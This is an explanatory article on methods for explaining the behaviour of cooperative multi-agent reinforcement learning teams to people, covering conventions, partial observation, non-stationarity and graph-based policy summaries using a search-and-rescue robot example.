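# Explaining the behaviour of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning systems to people

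## Teams of learning agents and what people ask about them

Explainable cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to describe to people the behaviour of software agents or robots that have learned to work as a team. The agents learn by trial and error, so no engineer writes down who should do which job or in what order. Any plan the team has exists only implicitly, usually in the weights of neural networks. People who supervise, repair or work beside the team can watch what it does, but from one run they learn little about what it would do in another situation, or why.

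### Learning from reward, alone and in a team

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. In the standard version that Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the agent observes the current state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

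$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. Many explanation methods use only trajectories, because researchers can collect them without looking inside the network.

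*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the cooperative case as the one in which all agents share a single, joint reward. At each step, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the environment responds to the combination. Each agent then gets its own observation, and the team gets one reward. The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agents do not see the true state directly, only the part that reaches their own sensors. Memory therefore helps, and Amato's policies take as input the agent's whole history of actions and observations. He warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse.

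The joint policy is the policies of all agents taken together. It fixes how likely each combination of actions is. When each agent $i$ acts on its own history $h_i$, the probability of a joint action is simply a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

If two robots each push a crate with probability 0.8, given what each has seen, they push together with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This formula has no term for coordination, so the teamwork has to come from individual policies that training has fitted to one another.

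### Three ways to train and run a team

Researchers sort training methods by how much information is available and when. Under centralized training and execution, one controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. Amato points out that an ordinary single-agent algorithm can do this if it treats the team's combined action as one large action, though the number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, controlled all its units this way.

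The most common arrangement is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observation, without a central controller. A typical component is the centralized critic, a network used only during training that estimates how good an action is, given the state and all agents' actions. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic computes $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, while the agent draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, which depends only on its own observation $o_i$.

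Under decentralized training and execution, each agent learns from its own actions and observations and the shared reward, with no central phase. In independent Q-learning, one of the simplest such methods, every agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too, which is called non-stationarity.

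For someone who wants an explanation, how the team runs matters more than how it learned. For example, the explanation "the ground robot turned back because the aerial robot had found a victim" can be literally true under a central controller, which has both robots' observations. Under decentralized execution, it can be true only if the ground robot saw the discovery itself or received a message about it.

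### The search-and-rescue grid

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate their methods with a small rescue mission. Three robots, one aerial and two on the ground, start in the same cell of a grid and have three tasks to complete:

- The aerial robot and one ground robot must together rescue a victim.
- The two ground robots must together remove an obstacle.
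- Any one robot can put out a fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it, so the obstacle has to go first.

A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell. Robots that complete a task together finish it at the same step and share the reward. This is a little looser than Amato's single team reward, but no robot can earn the reward for a shared task alone. The mission ends when all three tasks are done. The researchers describe a situation with six yes-or-no features, which record whether a robot has detected each task and whether a robot has completed it. Such a description is called an abstract state. It omits the robots' exact positions and keeps what a person would probably want to know.

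The rules allow many different plans. The fire must come after the obstacle, but the victim can come first, last or in between. Either ground robot can accompany the aerial one, and any of the three can handle the fire. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 plans, even without counting those in which two tasks finish at the same moment. Training settles on some of these plans, but a person who knows the rules perfectly still cannot tell which, and it would be even harder to tell with a larger grid or more robots.

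### What people ask, and who is asking

The questions that researchers have tried to answer about such teams fall into a few kinds:

- *What will the team do?* A policy summary answers this with a short account of what the team usually does, for the policy as a whole.
- *When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?* The person wants the conditions under which something happens. A close relative is "What does the aerial robot do when it detects the victim?", which starts from the condition and asks for the action.
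- *Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle?* The person expected one thing and saw another. An account of why one thing happened rather than the expected one is a contrastive explanation.
- *Who mattered?* The person wants each agent's contribution, the share of the team's result that belongs to it. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* criticizes earlier work for explaining agents' actions and states while leaving this out.

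A query-based explanation answers a particular question rather than giving a general account. Researchers chose the question types largely by extending earlier work on single agents, and these may not match what people would ask unprompted. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) provides some evidence from household robots. The study showed 100 people videos and written descriptions of robots working in the home, collected 1,893 questions from them, and sorted the questions into 12 categories. Most research in explainable robotics had dealt with "why" questions, but the participants asked about much more, from simple details of what the robot was doing to how it would act in hypothetical scenarios. They asked less often how the robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it behaved correctly, yet they ranked those questions as the most important. The participants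 were asking about a single robot, so the proportions may not carry over to teams. Still, a person who relies on three rescue robots has at least as much reason to ask what happens when something goes wrong, and a summary of the usual plan will not answer that question.

What counts as a good answer also depends on who is asking. A developer wants to find faults, and the conventional check is to plot the team's reward over the course of training. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues argue in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that relying on this curve alone can hide important facts about how the agents behave. One such fault is the "lazy agent". *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to training that gives agents the wrong credit for the team's result, so that they learn poor policies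 and stop cooperating towards the common goal. If a task needs fewer agents than the team has, the reward may look acceptable while one agent does almost nothing. The 2026 paper uses a measure from explainability research to test policies for coordination failures, and does not involve ordinary users.

An observer watches or supervises the team without acting in it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a human operator in the field who receives summaries of what the rescue robots generally do and can ask questions about them. The operator uses the answers to prioritize urgent tasks or move resources. For this, the operator needs to know whether the robots will have to deal with the obstacle before the fire, but doesn't need their network weights.

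A human teammate differs from an observer because the person's own actions are part of the team's task. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which the agent told its human partner its intentions in words. Participants' comments led the researchers to propose an agent that commits to an intention for longer than a single time step. A stated intention that changes a moment later is tolerable to an observer but not to a teammate who has already set off across the map to help.

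Most research on explaining cooperative teams is aimed at developers, observers or teammates, but other people also have an interest in explanations. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) lists regulatory compliance as one use, alongside debugging, teamwork and calibrating trust, which means helping people rely on a system as much as it deserves and no more.

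### Kinds of explanation

Researchers produce a post-hoc explanation after a team's policy has been trained. This doesn't change how the policy works, but the explanation may describe it wrongly. The alternative, which Qing and colleagues call intrinsic explainability, is to make the policy itself readable, for example as a small decision tree. The policy is then its own explanation, so the two cannot differ, but the readable form may limit performance.

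Explanations also differ in scope. Those that describe how the team behaves in general, across a whole policy, are often called global, and those that cover a single decision in one situation are often called local. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, finds no agreed classification, and proposes sorting methods by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of steps, or a particular action. For teams, the line between global and local is not sharp, because answers to questions vary in scope. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls policy summaries global and answers to questions "more local". But a good answer to "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?" has to cover every situation in which a rescue happens, whereas "Why don't robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle in this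 state?" is about one moment.

The most troublesome distinction is between faithful and helpful explanations. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the policy it describes, and helpful if it is useful to the reader. Most of the definitions of explainability that Qing and colleagues collect concern helpfulness. One defines it as the degree to which a person can understand the agent's decision, another as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the result. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. A complete log of every move each robot makes is faithful but nearly useless. "The ground robots clear the obstacle first because the fire is the greater danger" is easy to follow and may help someone predict the next move, but it could still be false, since the policy may contain nothing that corresponds to danger. Methods often have to trade one property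 against the other. Saulières describes a decision tree that imitates a trained game-playing agent. As the tree gets deeper, it performs more like the agent but becomes harder to read.

Teams add a difficulty, because a description can be true of the team as a whole without giving any agent's reason for acting. In their 2022 paper, Boggess and colleagues represent the joint policy as one rule that takes the states of all the robots together. They trained the robots with Shared Experience Actor-Critic, which their 2025 paper lists among the algorithms whose agents act on local observations. So a condition such as "when robot 1 detects the obstacle and robot 2 detects it too" may accurately identify when the two remove it, even if neither robot had access to the other's half of the condition. This may not matter much to an observer who wants to predict what the team will do, but it could mislead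 a developer looking for the cause of a fault.

### How the subject arose

The methods began in work on single agents, where Boggess and colleagues name three forerunners. In 2017, Hayes and Shah turned a robot's policy into short logical conditions and then into sentences. In 2018, Amir and Amir summarized an agent's behaviour with selected video clips. In 2019, Topin and Veloso grouped similar states into a graph small enough to inspect.

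*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019; presented at AAAI 2020) called for research on explaining decisions that involve several agents. It named this direction xMASE, for explainable decisions in multi-agent environments. Its examples involve people whose wishes conflict. In one, a ridesharing service puts Bob in a taxi with Alice and drops her off first, which annoys him. The service could tell Bob that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, or that she teaches at 8 am and would otherwise be late. The second reason might satisfy him better, but it reveals something about Alice. Such a system therefore has to weigh fairness, envy and privacy, and Kraus and colleagues judge its explanations by whether they leave the user more satisfied.

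This setting is quite different from a team of rescue robots, which share a goal, have no privacy to protect, and don't need to be persuaded to accept an outcome such as being dropped off second. Kraus and colleagues even exclude the scheduling of tasks to machines from their definition, because they consider such a system to be really a single agent. Later researchers on learned teams still cite the paper as a starting point, and parts of it apply to their work. Kraus and colleagues warn that irrelevant information accumulates as agents are added, so someone has to select what is relevant. They also insist on testing explanations with people, which most designers of explanation algorithms at the time did not do.

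In 2020, Kazhdan, Shams and Liò published MARLeME, a software library that turns the policies of several agents into graphs of competing arguments for actions. Boggess and colleagues object that it does not explicitly consider agents cooperating on the same task. Their 2022 paper mainly explains that cooperation, and by 2025 they had extended the approach to teams in which each agent has a separate policy and sees only its own surroundings.

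By 2025 there was enough work for a survey, *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, which arranges explainable cooperative systems on four levels. The first is individual behaviour, which in the rescue grid would include why one ground robot moved left. The second is interaction mechanisms, such as how the two ground robots come to arrive at the obstacle together. The third is team strategy emergence, or how an overall plan, such as dealing with the victim first and the fire last, arises from the separate policies. The fourth is system-level performance, which covers how well the mission goes and what that depends on. The levels sort explanations by scale, and a person may need explanations from several of them at once. For example, the operator who wants to know why the fire is still burning might get a correct answer at any of the four.

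## Why teammates make a policy harder to explain

A single trained agent is already hard to explain, and teammates make it harder. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists four problems: agents see only part of the environment, their teammates keep changing, the shared reward does not show which agent earned it, and the number of possibilities multiplies with each added agent. These are obstacles to training, and some of them disappear once training is over. A team that was easy to train can still be hard to describe. Five difficulties matter for explanation, and they overlap less than they first seem to.

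### Size

If each agent has 6 actions, a team of 3 has 6³ = 216 joint actions at every step, and a team of 9 has 6⁹ = 10,077,696. The number of possible situations grows in the same way. In the rescue grid, six yes-or-no features give one robot 64 possible abstract states and three robots 64³ = 262,144 combinations, although a trained team passes through only a small fraction of them. Time adds to the difficulty, and Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues call the decisions of several agents over time combinatorially more complex to interpret than individual, static decisions in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*.

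A single robot arm with nine joints and six settings per joint also has 10,077,696 combined actions, so large action spaces are not unique to teams. A decentralized team is even simpler in one respect, because each agent draws its action from its own policy. For any one set of histories, nine lists of six probabilities (54 numbers) therefore determine the probability of every joint action. The numbers become large again when a person wants to know what the team does across all the situations it may meet.

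Explanations usually describe abstract states, made up of chosen features, because raw observations are too large for a person to read and can differ from agent to agent, for example if the aerial robot had a camera and the ground robots had laser scanners. Boggess and colleagues leave the choice of features to the user, and a cause that is missing from the list cannot appear in the explanation. If the robots ran on batteries and one turned back because its charge was low, an explanation without a battery feature would cite whichever listed feature happened to change at the same moment. Teams also need features that describe relations between agents. In the 2022 method each feature is true or false of one robot's state, so "the other ground robot is nearer to the obstacle" can be a feature only if a robot's own state already records it.

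### Non-stationarity

Suppose a robot and its teammate meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each keeps to its own left or its own right, and they can pass only if both make the same choice. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they block each other. If the teammate keeps left 90% of the time, the robot's expected reward is 0.9 for keeping left and 0.1 for keeping right. If further training makes the teammate keep left only 60% of the time, the robot's expected reward for keeping left falls to 0.6, even though the corridor, the reward rule and the robot's own policy have not changed.

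When one agent changes its policy, the same action by another agent can have different consequences. This is called non-stationarity. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Non-stationarity also makes training records hard to interpret. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell whether a change in reward comes from an agent's own actions or from the other agents' new policies. A developer looking at the reward curve has the same difficulty.

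How much this matters for an explanation depends on which agents are still changing. While both robots are learning, any account of why one of them keeps left may be out of date after the next update. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Paranoia* that in coordination games each agent's learning makes it a source of noise for its partner, and that cooperation collapses once the noise passes a threshold. If both policies are frozen, the values stay at 0.9 and 0.1. If one robot is frozen but its teammate keeps learning, or the operator replaces the teammate, "This robot keeps left" is still true because the robot's policy is the same, but "It keeps left because left works" may have become false. The same applies when the teammate is a person who adapts to the robot.

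Most explanation methods describe finished policies, so it is natural to object that freezing the policies removes the problem. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, accept as much: if the other agents do not learn, single-agent algorithms suffice, even when the others act at random. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, show what the frozen problem looks like from the position of agent $i$. It is an ordinary single-agent problem with partial observation, but its hidden state contains the teammates' histories as well as the state of the world. The chance of reaching a next state $s'$ is

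$$\Pr(s' \mid s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$$

where $T$ describes how the world responds to the joint action, and $h_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the histories and actions of everyone except $i$. If the policies $\pi_j$ never change, neither does this probability.

The objection is therefore right about non-stationarity in the strict sense. Two runs of a frozen team may still differ because the policies are stochastic, but the policies themselves are the same in both runs. But the formula still places the teammates' policies inside what agent $i$ treats as the workings of the world, so "the teammate keeps left" counts as the same kind of fact as "the wall is solid". An explanation that treats everything outside the agent as environment will not distinguish the two, although an operator can replace a teammate more easily than a wall.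 The hidden state is also awkward to explain. Oliehoek and colleagues compare it to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about the inner workings of that person's brain and every image the person has seen.

Anyone who relies on an explanation of a frozen policy also needs to notice when the policy's teammates have changed, and a fall in reward can be a poor warning sign. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained a "speaker", which saw the colour of the goal and sent a message, together with a "listener", which saw the landmarks and had to move to the right one. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes they changed the landmarks' colours, so the agents' learned code might no longer fit. Average reward did not collapse. A statistical test on the raw rewards detected the change in only one of three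 runs, 4,178 episodes late. The same test on smoothed rewards reacted after about 52 episodes, but it had already raised about 300 false alarms. The researchers' own detector took about 262 episodes and raised about 8 false alarms beforehand. The experiment had very few runs and changed the environment rather than a teammate. Still, the change could break an agreement between two agents without an obvious drop in reward, and a new teammate could do the same.

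### Dependence on teammates

Once both corridor robots' policies are frozen, someone might ask why one of them keeps left. "Left has the higher value" is a correct answer, since left has a value of 0.9 and right has 0.1. But repeating the training from a different random starting point may lead the team to settle on the right instead, which swaps the two values even though the corridor and the reward are the same. The answer omits the teammate, even though left has the higher value only because the teammate keeps left.

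The two robots have a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarizes the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a regularity that settles a choice among alternatives and sustains itself. As long as one robot keeps left, the other does best to keep left too. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it. For example, drivers who all keep right can avoid collisions without knowing where anyone else is going.

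An earlier version of *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives a formal test. Two policies follow the same convention if, when paired, they score almost as well as each does with a copy of itself. They follow different conventions if the pairing costs them more than a set margin. Suppose that every robot keeps to its usual side 90% of the time, independently of its partner. The chances of passing are then:

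| | Partner usually keeps left | Partner usually keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot usually keeps left** | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| **Robot usually keeps right** | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Matching robots pass with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and mismatched ones with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Both teams do equally well with their own partners, so their rewards do not show which convention they follow. Researchers call the scores on the diagonal self-play and the others cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large gap between the two is a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions, which standard training methods typically produce.

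The convention is useful because it raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.82. Other-Play, a training method designed for unfamiliar partners, stops agents from choosing arbitrarily between equivalent options and then relying on that choice. In a corridor where left and right are exactly alike, robots trained this way have no basis for choosing a side and pass only half the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the same criticism of Other-Play and has agents read each other's attention instead. But with the convention, nothing in the task explains why the robots keep left rather than right. Each robot keeps left because the other one does, and they settled on that side by chance during training.

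An explanation may need to include very little about the teammate. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) groups teammates' policies by the best response to them. In the corridor, the best response is the same for every teammate that keeps left more than half the time, so it is enough to tell people that the other robot usually keeps left.

In larger tasks, nobody knows the convention in advance. Fukushima and Puphal looked for conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colour or number. They note that a drop in score with a new partner shows that a convention existed but not what it was. So they calculated how likely each played card was to fail, given only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints, and compared this with the actual failure rate. They applied this method to agents trained in levels, the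 first of which learns to take hints literally. At the fifth level, cards played immediately after a colour hint should have failed 41.1% of the time but failed only 0.8%. The agents apparently used a colour hint to mean "you can play this card". The researchers acknowledge that this is an interpretation, since a partner who hints at playable cards would also produce a gap between the two rates.

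They also tested how much the conventions mattered by blocking them. When they prevented agents from playing a card right after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap one at a time lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. The agents could apparently convey the same meaning in another way as long as one was available. A developer who removes conventions one by one to see which matter could therefore wrongly conclude that hardly any do.

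### Partial observation

A single agent may also see only part of the state, but everything that influences its choice is in one history. The facts that explain a team's joint result may be spread across several agents' histories.

When the speaker and listener from the earlier example succeed, "The team went to the red landmark because red was the goal" is true of the pair. But the listener never saw the goal, and the speaker never saw where the landmarks were. The listener moved because of a message, which had meaning only because the two agents had developed a code in training. A full explanation needs the speaker's observation, the code and the listener's observation. A person watching the whole map can easily miss this and assume that the agents see the whole map too.

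The order of events can also get lost. Boggess and colleagues (2025) point out that decentralized agents may have no common clock, and that each agent observes only its own contribution and reward. If two robots finish unrelated tasks in different parts of the map, neither robot's record shows which task was finished first.

Partial observation and dependence on teammates are separate problems. The corridor robots may see everything and still block each other. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) notes that even when all agents observe the full state, whoever computes their individual policies must take care to avoid coordination errors. Publishing the speaker's code, meanwhile, would not let the listener see the goal. But partial observation may make dependence on teammates worse. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*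 (2025) suggests that agents with a limited view form arbitrary conventions to cope with their uncertainty. In its test, agents saw a 3 × 3 window of a 5 × 5 grid. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.03 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained across many environments scored 0.74. The layouts were also new, so the low score does not isolate the effect of conventions.

### Joint behaviour that separate reports hide

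Suppose two robots each do one of three tasks, A, B or C. In 40% of runs, robot 1 does A and robot 2 does B. In another 30%, robot 1 does B and robot 2 does A. In the remaining 30%, robot 1 does B and robot 2 does C. Robot 1 therefore does B 60% of the time, and robot 2 does B 40% of the time, A 30% and C 30%. B is the most likely task for each robot, yet they never both do B.

Someone who received only the two separate reports, and assumed that the robots choose independently, would expect both to do B in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of runs. That would be the most likely outcome of all. The reports would be equally accurate for a quite different team:

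| Robot 1, robot 2 | This team | Guess from separate reports | A different team with the same reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| B, A | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| B, C | 30% | 18% | 20% |
| B, B | 0% | 24% | 40% |
| A, A | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| A, C | 0% | 12% | 10% |

If each task needs only one robot, the first team never duplicates work, while the other does so in 70% of runs. Describing each robot separately, by how often it does each task, cannot show that difference.

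This is consistent with the rule that a decentralized joint policy is the product of the individual policies, because the rule applies to given histories, whereas the percentages are averages over many histories. Suppose both robots can see a signal lamp. When it is red, they do A and B respectively; when it is green, B and A; when it is blue, B and C. For each colour, both choices are certain and the product is exact. The pattern disappears from the separate reports because they leave out the lamp. The difficulty therefore comes from summarizing and can arise without hidden information, since both robots see the lamp. It arises only when the summary omits something that links the robots' choices, as short summaries tend to do.

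### Can single-agent explanations be put side by side?

Methods for explaining single agents are older and more numerous than methods for teams, so it is tempting to run one on each agent and hand over the results together. Boggess and colleagues argued in 2022 that existing single-agent work was not suitable for the challenges of teams, and in 2025 they criticized multi-agent methods that aggregate agents' behaviour in a "naive or disjointed manner". Spelled out, the argument against side-by-side explanations would run roughly as follows:

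1. A single-agent explanation relates one agent's actions to that agent's observations and rewards, and treats its teammates as part of the environment.
2. People who ask about a team want to understand its joint behaviour, such as why two robots never take the same task.
3. Joint behaviour does not follow from descriptions of each agent taken separately.
4. An explanation has to contain enough information for the thing it explains to follow, or at least to become more likely than the alternatives.
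5. Therefore single-agent explanations, put side by side, cannot explain a team.

The argument is sound for explanations that report frequencies or values. The table of tasks shows that accurate frequencies for each robot can fit opposite kinds of teamwork. If an explanation gives "Left has the higher value" for each corridor robot, both statements are true, but the reader has to work out that each depends on the other.

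Explanations of individual agents can be enough to explain a team's joint behaviour. Complete descriptions of all the individual policies, together with the rules of the environment, determine the probability of every possible run. Nobody could calculate those probabilities in their head for three neural networks, but the obstacle is the length and effort of the calculation. Short descriptions can also be enough if they mention what links the agents. For example, "robot 1 does A when the lamp is red" and "robot 2 does B when the lamp is red" are both single-agent explanations, and from them the reader can predict exactly what happens when the lamp is red. This works only if the agents' remaining choices are independent of one another, given the circumstances named in the explanations.

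The claim about what people want is also only partly true, since an operator who asks why the aerial robot turned back may be satisfied with "its battery was low". Tools built for single networks can still be useful when there are several. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) propose using such tools on trained multi-agent models, including to study how swarms coordinate. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not demonstrate that this works.

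Oliehoek and colleagues offer a middle course, although they wanted to simplify planning, not explain behaviour to people. They note that a waiter may not need to know how the cook prepares the food, only how long it will take. They call such compressed information an influence, and prove that if the teammates' policies are fixed, an agent can use it in place of the full policies and still compute an exact best response. In one example, two robots search a house for a lost object, and each affects the other's local problem only through a variable that records whether either has found it. An explanation of one robot could therefore treat it almost as a single agent, as long as it also said how likely the teammate was to find the object and when. The length of this addition depends on the task. One number is enough for the waiter, but the addition would be longer for two robots carrying a table,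 because they affect each other at every step.

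## Summaries of who does what and in what order

An operator who has to plan around a whole team needs an account of all its members at once, although one fact about a teammate may be enough to explain a single robot's behaviour. A policy summary describes the team's policy as a whole, whereas a replay shows every step of one run. The replay is accurate about that run, but the viewer has to work out which moves mattered and cannot tell whether the team would do the same next time. A summary leaves out most steps and presents those it keeps as typical, so it can omit important steps or make unusual behaviour look typical.

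Some summaries of single agents consist of selected footage. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes HIGHLIGHTS, the method behind Amir and Amir's video clips, as choosing a fixed number of short sequences from recorded runs. It selects important states, in which the choice of action had a big effect on the outcome. According to Saulières, it measures importance using the agent's own estimates of how good each action is, and each clip includes some states before and after the important one. In the rescue grid, such clips might show two robots arriving at the obstacle, but the viewer would have to work out the order of the tasks. Boggess and colleagues' summaries instead show only which tasks were completed, by which robots and in what order.

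### Building a graph from sampled runs

The 2022 method treats the team as if it had a single policy and starts from yes-or-no features chosen by the user. Each abstract state of the team records whether each feature is true of each robot. With 6 features and 3 robots, each state has 18 yes-or-no values, so there are 262,144 possible states.

The paper prints the upper bound on the number of states as $2^{|F|^N}$ for $|F|$ features and $N$ robots. Read in the usual way, this gives $2^{6^3} = 2^{216}$, or about 10⁶⁵ states, for six features and three robots. The construction allows only $(2^{|F|})^N = 2^{|F| \cdot N}$, so the printed bound probably has a bracketing error.

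Next, the researchers run the trained team and record samples, each containing the team's state, its joint action and the next state. They convert both states in each sample into abstract states, draw a transition between them labelled with the joint action, and count how often each transition occurs. In the rescue grid, this produced 577 transitions and only 63 abstract states, about 0.02% of those the features allow. Many of the other states are impossible under the rules, such as one in which the aerial robot has rescued the victim but neither ground robot has.

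Boggess and colleagues call this graph sound because every transition in it matches at least one decision they sampled. But Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) point out in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* that a graph built from samples may not contain everything the policy can do.

Dividing the counts turns them into probabilities, which depend on the divisor. Suppose the team visits some state 100 times. It attempts the rescue 95 times and succeeds 76 times, and it attempts to remove the obstacle 5 times and always succeeds. Dividing by all visits gives probabilities of 0.76 for a successful rescue and 0.05 for a successful removal. Dividing by the attempts at each action gives 0.80 and 1.00, so the rarely chosen action has the higher probability. The 2022 paper mentions only "frequency counting". The 2023 paper defines transition probabilities separately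 for each state and joint action, which matches the second calculation. A summary of what the team usually does needs the first, because the second leaves out how likely the team is to choose each action.

### The likeliest path

People can't read a graph with 577 transitions, so the method looks for the most probable path from the starting state to one in which all the tasks are done. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities $T$ of its transitions. The method gives each transition a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its probability:

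$$-\log \prod_t T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_t -\log T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns the highest probability into the lowest total weight. For example, transitions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 have weights of 0.223 and 0.693 (using natural logarithms). These add up to 0.916, the weight of their product, 0.4. The most probable path is therefore the shortest path through the weighted graph. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can find it without listing every path. It works outwards from the start, always continuing from the unprocessed state closest to the start. The algorithm requires that no weight is negative, which holds here because no probability exceeds 1.

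In the rescue grid the likeliest path has 8 states. The method goes through them in order, notes any task that a robot has just completed, and skips the steps at which nobody completed anything. The result is a small task chart:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aerial robot** | Victim | – | Fire |
| **Ground robot 1** | – | Obstacle | – |
| **Ground robot 2** | Victim | Obstacle | – |

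Robots with the same task in the same column completed it together. The rules allow at least 18 plans, and the chart specifies one of them. An operator can see from the chart that the fire will probably burn until the other two tasks are done.

To fill in the chart, the method has to distinguish tasks that a robot has just completed from those it completed earlier. In the 2022 version, a completion feature is true only at the step when the robot finishes the task and receives its reward. In the 2023 paper's example, the feature stays true afterwards, and each robot has three digits, for fire, obstacle and victim. The state (000, 100, 100) means that robots II and III have put out the fire. In the next state, (010, 110, 100), robots I and II have also removed the obstacle, and the method identifies only the obstacle as newly completed because the fire was already out. Features that stay true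 have the advantage that the abstract state always shows which tasks remain.

Boggess and colleagues tested the 2022 method on rescue missions, a warehouse where robots deliver items, and a foraging game where agents collect food. The method produced every summary within a second on a laptop.

| Mission | Agents | Abstract states reached | Transitions | States on likeliest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
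| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 | 8 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 | 23 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 | 24 |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | 5,841 | 13 |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | 1,500 | 15 |

The sizes of the graphs in the table depend at least as much on the mission as on the number of agents. The exponential growth with the number of agents that the researchers describe is true of the upper bound, but the fifth rescue robot added only 15% more states, and the graph for 19 warehouse robots is much smaller than the one for 4 rescue robots. The larger graphs may also be based on little data. The researchers trained and evaluated each model for at most 10,000 steps. If each step gave one sample, the 5,048 transitions of the four-robot mission had fewer than two samples each on average, which is too few to estimate their probabilities reliably.

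### When the likeliest path misleads

The most likely path may not show the most likely plan, because several paths can lead to the same task chart. Suppose the team follows plan X, in which it rescues the victim first, in 60% of runs and plan Y, in which it removes the obstacle first, in 40%. Plan X has three paths, each with a probability of 20%: the aerial robot detects the fire on the way, a ground robot does, or neither does. Plan Y has only one path, with a probability of 40%. Dijkstra's algorithm selects plan Y because its path has a weight of 0.92, compared with 1.61 for each path of plan X. The operator therefore sees a chart of the plan that the team follows less often. The error occurs because the feature "fire detected" splits plan X into three paths, although the chart doesn't show who detected the fire.

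Time spent in one abstract state can have a similar effect. Suppose the team chooses plan X in 60% of runs, but its robots then walk for an average of five steps before any feature changes. Under the counting rule, each step is a sample, and on average four of the five lead back to the same abstract state. The transition out of that state then has a probability of only 0.2, so the path for plan X has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If plan Y has no such walk, its path keeps its probability of 0.4 and is again the more probable.

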